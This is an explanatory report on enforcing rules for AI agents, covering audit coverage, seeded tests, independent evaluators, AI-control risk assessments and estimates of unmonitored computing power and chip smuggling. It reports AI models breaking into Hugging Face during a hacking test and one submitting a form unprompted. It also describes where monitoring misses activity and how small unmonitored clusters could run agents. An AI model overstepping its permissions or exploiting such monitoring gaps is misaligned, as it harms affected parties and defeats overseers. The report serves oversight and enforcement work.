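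An independent check can separate good compliance from weak enforcement. Suppose that two marketplaces each handle 100,000 agent orders a year and sanction five violations. Reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen orders at each:

| | First marketplace | Second marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found in 1,000 orders | 1 | 60 |
| Estimated violations in a year | 100 | 6,000 |
| Sanctions | 5 | 5 |
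| Sanctioned-violation rate | 5% | 0.08% |

The estimate for the first marketplace is very uncertain because it depends on a single violation. The true number could be more than 500, but that would still be less than a tenth of the second marketplace's total. The first marketplace has few sanctions mainly because its agents follow the rules, although it also misses most violations. The second has few because it hardly enforces its rules.

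In Europe, the AI Office identified more than 30 companies without the required summaries, so good compliance cannot fully explain the lack of sanctions. Some of these companies may not be in violation yet. According to the law firm WSGR, providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, so a compliance rate should exclude those models until then. For the remaining companies, the AI Office could publish how many produced a summary after its request, how many received a penalty and how many did neither. If most produced a summary, the requests worked and few penalties were necessary.

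### Certainty and severity of punishment

Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment does. The evidence for certainty comes almost entirely from studies of the chance of being caught, so it provides less support for raising the chance that people who are caught will be punished. The finding supports investing in detection and attribution before raising maximum fines.

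The largest fines attract attention even when nobody has paid one. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of paying €9 billion, its expected cost is €90 million, the same as for a 50% chance of paying €180 million. A company that considered only expected cost would treat the two equally, but Nagin's conclusion suggests that people respond more to the more likely fine. Raising a fine also stops adding deterrence once the fine exceeds what the principal can pay. A company with €1 million in assets has no more to lose from a €50 million fine than from a €5 million one.

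It is less clear how far the research applies when one party bears the sanction and another acts. Nagin reviewed studies of people who could weigh the risk of being caught before they broke the law. With an agent, the risk of a sanction reduces violations only if it leads the principal to take precautions and those precautions work. Suppose a higher chance of being caught leads half of all principals to tighten their agents' limits, and tighter limits prevent 60% of violations. If the principals initially had similar numbers of violations, the total falls by 30%. If the new limits prevent only 10%, the total falls by 5%.

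The Philadelphia tip shows why the second step matters. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. A larger potential fine for Anthropic would probably not have changed what the model did during the task, but a ban on submitting forms might have. The threat of a fine could have helped only by leading Anthropic to write that ban beforehand. Anderson reports that Anthropic has since said it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Testers can check whether this works by giving the model the same tasks before and after the change.

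After a sanction, enforcers should track whether the principal changed its agents' permissions, instructions or training, how long the change took, and whether the agents' violation rate then fell. If principals make changes but the violation rate stays the same, finding out why the precautions failed will probably help more than raising the fine.

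## Measuring audit coverage

An audit is a systematic search, by software, people or both, for violations in agents' activity. Measuring an audit's coverage shows how much it is likely to find. Anthropic learned of its models' four break-ins by searching its own transcripts, and it would have found fewer if it had searched fewer transcripts or searched less carefully.

A company can state its coverage as a single percentage, the share of activity it examines. That figure is easy to raise because software can scan almost everything, but it doesn't show whether the software recognises a violation or whether anyone reads the results. A useful report covers four properties, which the table applies to the marketplace where the dental practice's agent shops:

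| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The share of activity examined | Software checks 99.9% of agents' orders |
| Depth | What the examiner can see | The software sees each order and the buyer's registered limit, but not the agent's instructions |
| Accuracy | The share of seeded violations caught | The software flags 60 of 100 planted violations |
| Independence | Who examines, and who controls what they publish | The marketplace's own staff run the audit |

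The depth of an audit determines which violations an examiner can find. An examiner who saw only the $1,900 glove order would have no reason to question it. One who also saw the $500 limit would recognise a violation, and one who saw the agent's instructions could tell whether somebody at the practice had told it to ignore the limit. A single percentage can't capture these differences, so an audit report should list the kinds of records the examiner could see.

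Measuring the breadth of audits requires counting all activity, including activity that nobody examines. A marketplace can count its own orders, but a figure for a whole country would also have to include agents running on computers the auditors do not know about. This is one reason to estimate computing power outside monitored clusters.

### How 99.9% coverage can become 30%

Suppose that software scans 99.9% of agents' activity and flags 60% of the seeded violations it scans, and that half of all flags reach a person. If real violations are as easy to catch as the seeded ones, 10,000 of them would pass through the audit like this:

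| Stage | Share that passes | Violations left |
|---|---|---|
| All violations | | 10,000 |
| Software scans the activity | 99.9% | 9,990 |
| Software flags the violation | 60% | 5,994 |
| A person reads the flag | 50% | 2,997 |

People see about 30% of violations, or 2,997. Scanning the last 0.1% of activity would add only three to that number, while having people read every flag would double it.

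The detection rate in the enforcement chain differs somewhat from the 30%. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the genuine violations they read about, the audit detects 24%. Complaints from sellers could then raise the overall rate by revealing violations that the software missed.

Human attention can also decline while the other figures stay the same. Suppose the software produces 5,000 flags a week and the reviewers can read 2,500. If agents' activity doubles and the company hires no more reviewers, the software will produce 10,000 flags and the reviewers will read only a quarter of them. The share of violations that get human attention falls from 30% to 15%, although the software still scans 99.9% of activity and is as accurate as before. Reading the most serious flags first would limit the damage, but the company should still publish the number of unread flags.

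### Designing seeded tests

Auditors running a seeded test should mix the planted violations into normal activity and follow each one through the audit. The staff who review flags should not know which records are planted, because they may read those records more carefully than usual. The auditors need a private list of the planted records so that nobody penalises a real customer for an invented violation.

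The result depends on how closely the planted violations resemble real ones. Suppose auditors plant 50 blatant violations and 50 subtle ones, and the software flags 48 of the blatant ones and 12 of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. If 80% of real violations are subtle, the software would catch only about 38% of all real violations. Auditors should publish separate results for each kind of violation and use random audits to estimate how common each kind is.

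They should also plant harmless records that look slightly unusual, to measure false alarms. If 100 of a million sessions contain a violation, and the software flags 60 of those along with 1% of the harmless sessions, reviewers will have to find 60 violations among about 10,000 flags, which most organisations could not read carefully.

A test with 100 planted violations gives only a rough estimate of the software's accuracy. If the software catches 60, its true accuracy on violations of that kind could be from about 50% to 70%, so a fall to 55% in the next test may be due to chance. Reusing some test cases each year makes a real change easier to see, provided that the software's developers never see those cases.

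### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said that its monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, mainly in custom or local setups, and that it was working to close the gap. This is an unusually specific figure for breadth. Depth is also high in standard deployments, where the monitor has access to the whole conversation, including the model's written reasoning and tool use.

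If violations were 100 times as common in the unmonitored setups as elsewhere, the missing 0.1% of traffic would contain about 9% of all violations. In the worked example, this would lower the share of violations that get human attention only from 30% to 27%, so accuracy and human review would still be the larger weaknesses.

Human reviewers see only the interactions that OpenAI's monitor flags. This protects employees' privacy, but it also means reviewers cannot discover what the monitor missed. The figure also describes only one use of agents, helping staff to write code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were instead taking a hacking test.

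Anthropic missed some break-ins in its July audit. It noticed this while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside examiner.

Anthropic's much larger second search shows that covering more transcripts can mean examining most of them less closely. The first stage covered all 481 million transcripts, but looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that this stage flagged. Anthropic could truthfully give either number as its coverage, so a report should specify what kind of examination each number refers to.

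This search also found the four known incidents, which is a limited check on its accuracy. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Incidents the company already knows about may also be easier to find than unknown ones.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of realistic planted attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

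### Random and targeted audits

A targeted audit examines the activity most likely to contain violations, while a random audit gives every action a known chance of selection. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both. It chooses most of the tax returns it audits because something about them suggests an error, which makes good use of its auditors' time. But people whose returns look suspicious are not typical taxpayers, so the IRS cannot use those audits alone to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide.

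The IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, including many that look ordinary. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It adjusts the estimate upwards because even careful auditors miss some unreported income. The random audits also help the IRS choose better targets for its other audits, since they show which features of a return are associated with errors.

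The same two methods would give very different results for AI agents. Suppose that agents on a marketplace take 10 million actions in a year, and reviewers can examine 3,000 of them:

| | Targeted audit | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions examined | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Violations found | 150 | 3 |
| Share of examined actions | 5% | 0.1% |
| Implied total for all 10 million | Cannot be estimated | About 10,000 |

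Applying the targeted audit's 5% violation rate to all activity would give 500,000 violations, about 50 times too many. The targeted audit is still far better for enforcement, because it produces 150 cases to pursue instead of three. A marketplace with a limited budget could spend most of it on targeted audits and keep a small random sample to measure how much the targeted audits miss.

Trends in targeted audits are also hard to interpret. If the share of examined actions with violations rises from 5% to 8%, agents may be behaving worse or reviewers may be choosing better targets. A random audit avoids this problem if reviewers are equally thorough each year. But with only three violations found, the estimated total ranges from roughly 2,000 to 29,000, so only a very large change would be detectable.

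The main objection to random audits is that they examine people whom nobody suspects. A tax audit takes up the taxpayer's time and causes worry, and an audit of AI agents can let a stranger read someone's medical questions or a company's confidential code. Auditors can reduce the intrusion by removing names and limiting what reviewers see, but removing too much makes the audit less thorough and may hide the violations it is meant to find.

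### What a clean audit can rule out

When a random audit finds no violations at all, the rule of three gives a limit on how common they could still be:

**highest plausible violation rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of random checks**

The rule gives the violation rate above which a clean result would be very unlikely. If a share *p* of actions are violations, the chance that *n* random checks are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. A higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 3 ÷ *n* an upper limit with 95% confidence.

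If 3,000 random checks find no violations, the violation rate could still be about 0.1%, or up to 10,000 violations across 10 million actions. If activity grew to 100 million actions and another 3,000 checks found none, the upper limit would still be about 0.1%, but that would allow up to 100,000 violations.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they catch only 60% in seeded tests, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%, or nearly 17,000 violations in 10 million actions. The rule also assumes that the checks are independent. If the 3,000 actions came from just 30 agents, and a faulty setting would make an agent break a rule every time, the audit would be closer to 30 checks than 3,000, and up to about 10% of agents could have the fault.

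Random audits are a poor way to rule out rare, severe violations. Showing that there are at most 100 violations in 10 million actions would take about 300,000 random checks that find no violations. For something as serious as a break-in, even 100 would be far too many. Enforcers need targeted searches for such cases, along with tests that use planted violations to measure how reliable the searches are.

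### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside examiner can also assess a company's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It makes three main kinds of claim: that the models are unlikely to have a strong ability to act covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm if it had.

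Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusions.

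Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. If limited capabilities are the main reason the risk is low, it could grow as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are now.

Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A score for Anthropic's audit coverage based only on its public disclosures would probably have been too high.

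Redwood Research argues that a clean result from any assessment is reassuring only if the assessment reliably detects problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem, and the assessment never gives a false alarm. If the assessment detects 95% of serious problems, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it detects only 20%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

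### How independent the examiners are

Independence does not belong in the multiplication that produced the 30%, but it affects how far outsiders can trust the other figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces much deeper access for METR than the researchers had for their review. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

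| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, and they can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the first tier.

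Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The restriction on customer data seriously limits breadth, because it probably excludes most of what customers' agents do. Outside experts are also concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, a problem that more access would not solve. A company could replace a critical reviewer with a more lenient one, so a record of audits should include who chose the reviewer, who paid, and whether the company has changed reviewers.

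Outsiders may be unable to check an audit's conclusions even when the auditor had deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data and let it interview researchers, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

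Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. The number of redactions is also a poor measure of openness, because the review of the risk report had none even though the reviewers had seen far less.

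### Outside audits under the White House accord

External audits may soon become more common among American AI companies. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, single-page agreement. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and a review by the company's board.

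On 3 December the White House announced dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports:

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
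| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The number of companies with an external auditor could therefore reach six out of six by the end of the year. That would show the companies had kept a promise, but not how much the auditors could examine. One auditor might have access like METR's, while another might read only one document and need permission to publish.

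No common standard for these audits appears to exist yet. The standards due in January cover the companies' own controls, not how an auditor should test them. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", so they will help write any standard that emerges.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that auditors have much to verify so far. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She concludes that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it.

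Her objection is strongest for audits of whether a model is safe. Auditors have a much narrower task when they check whether agents kept to a spending limit or whether a monitor caught planted violations, and they can do it without determining what a model would do in a crisis. They could also test one another's work now. If two auditors received the same records with 20 planted violations, and one found 18 while the other found 7, a clean report from the first would deserve much more confidence.

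## Estimating the computing power outside monitored clusters

Agents need chips to run, so whoever controls the chips can stop them. Enforcers can therefore act even when they cannot find an agent's principal. A court can order a company to switch off its servers, and a regulator can tell a cloud provider to close a customer's account. But somebody has to receive the order, so this works only for chips the authorities know about.

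A cluster is a group of AI chips that work together. It counts as monitored if a body with the power to intervene knows where it is, who owns it and what its users do with it. Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A newer chip may count as two or more.

### Unlisted, unknown, diverted and unsupervised chips

Discussions of "hidden" computing power often mix four categories:

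| Category | Example | Who could still act |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted in public data | A bank's AI servers that no researcher has written about | The bank's regulator, if it knows about them |
| Unknown to any government | A cluster in a warehouse, bought through shell companies | No authority, until someone finds it |
| Illegally diverted | Chips exported to Malaysia and smuggled into China | Chinese authorities, who may know where the chips are |
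| Known but not supervised | A large cloud data centre whose customers no authority checks | The cloud provider and the government of that country |

One chip can belong to several categories. An indicator of enforcement should focus on the unknown and the unsupervised chips, because no authority can notice what agents do on them, but the best published estimates cover the other two categories.

Whether to count diverted chips depends on whose enforcement the indicator measures. American officials cannot inspect a smuggled chip in Shanghai, but Chinese officials can. The chip's owner may have no reason to hide it from them, because China does not ban the sale of such chips.

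### How Epoch AI finds data centres

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and their own earlier work, and then study them in satellite images. Large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. When the researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

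The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a site can do, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The estimate takes five steps:

1. The researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans.
2. They convert these figures into cooling capacity, using a statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products.
3. They subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the power available for computing equipment.
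4. They divide by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they do not know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.
5. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip relative to an H100.

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for computing equipment. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and needs another 740 watts for the equipment around it, the site can power about 57,000 chips. If each chip is twice as fast as an H100, that makes about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

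Permits provide a check on these estimates. Backup generators usually run on diesel and need an air-quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Estimates are not usually that close. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates for computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

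Some sites are much harder to assess. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Sites under 100 megawatts attract less attention, and Epoch AI acknowledges that together they could contain a significant amount of computing power. Even when Epoch AI has measured a site well, it often does not know who uses the chips, because many of AI companies' rental deals with cloud providers are secret. A data centre can therefore be in the database without meeting the criteria for a monitored cluster.

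### Why the listed share rose from 15% to 46%

The database covered 13 large American sites when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their capacity at 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% after rounding. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. On 3 December the estimate was 46%.

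The listed share has tripled because researchers added more sites, including many outside the United States. Listing a data centre does not give any government power over it. The share could also fall without any loss of enforcement if companies installed chips faster than researchers could find them. This is plausible, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

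The December estimate has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing power may be missing from the database. The rise of two percentage points since September is far too small to treat as a real change.

The database would be more useful to an enforcer as a list of sites to ask about. Auditors could give a regulator the locations of 50 listed data centres in its country and ask who owns each one and who its main users are. If the regulator could name the owners of 45 but the users of only 15, it would have the information it needs to monitor at most 30% of them. Auditors should weight the result by capacity, since one site may have a hundred times as many chips as another. The result would probably overstate how much the regulator knows about data centres in the country as a whole, because the sites researchers find most easily are also the ones a regulator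 is most likely to know.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power but about 3% of the world's. The estimate leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent remotely, a practice that was generally legal at the time.

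Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity and combined them. One starts with diversion, when chips leave the legal supply chain. It draws on 12 alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases account for nine-tenths of this total.

- **Supermicro:** US prosecutors allege that employees of this server maker diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, though it also alleges that most of the servers went there.
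- **Megaspeed:** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its data centres. If the other 50,000 turned up somewhere legal, the total for all 12 cases would fall by almost 40%.

The other estimate starts with resale inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Values near the middle of those ranges, such as 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then increased its result to account for the around 18% of smuggled chips that it assumed reach their users without passing through a vendor.

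| | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than the interval for either estimate because averaging the two partly cancels their errors. The errors cancel less if both estimates rely on the same evidence. Both estimates include the same five cases, and some of the chips that reporters saw for sale in China may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The combined interval may therefore be too narrow.

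#### The effect of the assumed detection rate

The diversion estimate depends most on a number that nobody has measured, the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have found. Epoch AI's median assumption is 25%, and its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. (A note in the same report gives 10% to 60%.)

A median of 530,000 and a detection rate of 25% imply that, after discounts for doubtful allegations, the known cases amount to about 130,000 H100-equivalents. The same evidence gives very different totals at other detection rates:

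| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Most of the diversion estimate's range comes from the assumed share of chip smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considers closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It also expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither measures how much chip smuggling goes undetected.

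Anyone tracking the estimate over time should check whether the assumed detection rate is still reasonable. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling. If the bill became law and doubled the detection rate from 25% to 50%, investigators would find twice as many smuggled chips even if smuggling stayed the same. An estimate that still assumed 25% would wrongly double.

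#### How the estimate compares with others

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000 chips. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents, with 159,000 for Epoch AI and 103,000 for CNAS, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the faster chips. An indicator that switched from counting chips to counting computing power could therefore show a jump even if smuggling had not changed.

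The similarity between the two results is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI based much of its resale model on CNAS's. Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per H100-equivalent in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently, so some of the difference may not be smuggling. But it covers only one route, and it makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

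### Calculating what is left over

An indicator needs the amount of computing power outside monitored clusters, whether or not anyone smuggled it. The most direct way to estimate this is by subtraction:

**unmonitored computing power = chips sold − chips retired − chips in monitored clusters**

All three quantities should be in H100-equivalents. With invented round numbers, the calculation might look like this:

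| | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 30 million | 27 to 33 million |
| Retired | 2 million | 1 to 3 million |
| In monitored clusters | 18 million | 15 to 21 million |
| Unmonitored | 10 million | 5.6 to 14.4 million |

If the three errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(3² + 1² + 3²), or about 4.4 million. If they all pushed the estimate in the same direction, it could be as low as 3 million or as high as 17 million. Subtraction makes the relative error much larger. Sales in this example are accurate to within 10%, but the unmonitored amount is accurate only to within 44%.

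The unmonitored share of the 28 million H100-equivalents still in service would be 36%, with a range of about 23% to 49%. An error in the inputs could easily cause an apparent fall to 30% the following year.

Sales are the easiest of the three inputs to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated total sales of more than 15 million H100-equivalents from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' research. The 3% figure in the smuggling report implies about 22 million by the end of 2025, and the total has grown quickly since then. Retirements are harder because owners rarely announce when they switch off old chips.

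No organisation appears to publish the amount of computing power in monitored clusters. Epoch AI's 46% figure is not a substitute, because Epoch AI cannot order anyone to stop an agent. A government could begin by counting as monitored only the data centres whose owners report their main users to it. The figure would be low at first, and increases would reflect better monitoring.

Smuggled chips are already in the sales figure because their makers sold them, so adding Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 to the result would count them twice. Treating every chip that a company has bought as part of its monitored clusters can make the result too low. If Megaspeed's data centres were monitored, for example, an auditor should subtract the 86,000 chips that Nvidia could account for, not the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported.

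The amount of unmonitored computing power matters as well as its share of the total. If the stock in service doubled from 28 million to 56 million and the unmonitored share fell from 36% to 25%, the unmonitored amount would still rise from 10 million to 14 million. More agents could then run outside monitoring, even though monitoring covered a larger share of the stock.

### What a small cluster can run

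How much unmonitored computing power matters depends on how many chips an agent needs. The companies that make the most capable models run them on servers they own or rent, so they can cut off a user. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can download the model and run it. No vendor can then see what the model is doing or switch it off.

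The best open-weight models are close behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The delay depends on the skill, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, which matters more for break-ins.

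Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 could hold the model, and 48 would leave some room for the agents' working data. With Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment, 48 H100s would need about 60 kilowatts. Epoch AI is likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, which is more than a thousand times as much power.

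If such a cluster can run 100 agents at once, twelve could run 1,200, about as many as METR found on the improvised message board at OpenAI, though the clusters' agents might be less capable. The twelve clusters would contain 576 chips, or roughly 0.003% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is too small a share for any estimate of the global total to reveal.

Computing power is a much better guide than the number of clusters to how many agents can run outside anyone's control. On the same assumptions, the 10 million unmonitored H100-equivalents in the worked example could run about 20 million agents, while the twelve small clusters could run only 1,200. Epoch AI estimates that five easily identifiable companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Orders to these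 companies could therefore cover most of it, provided the companies knew which customers to cut off.

Those customers are becoming somewhat easier to identify. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of how much computing power five leading AI developers use, regardless of who owns the chips. The estimates help show how much of the cloud providers' capacity goes to a few large customers, but not what the remaining customers do with theirs.

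Controls on large clusters can also slow the development of new open-weight models, because training one takes far more chips than running it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because new American rules make it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries. The developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed releases for this reason. But nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, and even with a nine-month delay, small clusters would be able to run models as capable as today's best public ones before the end of 2027.

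A useful indicator would give separate figures for large and small clusters, divided at perhaps 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would also track how far open-weight models are behind frontier models and how many chips are needed to run the best open-weight model. If that number fell from 48 to 8, many more people could run capable agents without being noticed, even if unmonitored computing power stayed the same.

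### Verifying where chips are

A chip's response time could also help to verify its location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a method in which trusted "landmark" servers in data centres around the world send signals to a chip and time its replies. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply within ten milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. GPS is less suitable, since attackers can fake its signals and data centre walls often block them.

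CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *Tracking AI Chips* that this method is feasible and would generate leads for investigators, but has significant shortcomings. It recommends following up the leads with physical inspections. One of the researchers told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections alone in all of them.

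Reports on such a system should count chips that do not respond separately from those that respond from the wrong place. Suppose that a regulator checks 10,000 exported chips. It confirms that 9,400 are near their registered sites, finds 100 in other countries and gets no response from 500. Inspectors then look for 50 of the unresponsive chips, chosen at random, and find 40 at their registered sites, switched off or broken. The other ten are missing, which suggests that about 100 of the 500 are missing. The best estimate is that about 200 of the 10,000 chips, or 2%, have been moved or lost, which is twice the estimate that ignores the unresponsive chips.

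#### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, American law does not require location verification, but it may soon. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported at the time that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

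The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The objection is sound, and the department could meet it by making the inspections random.

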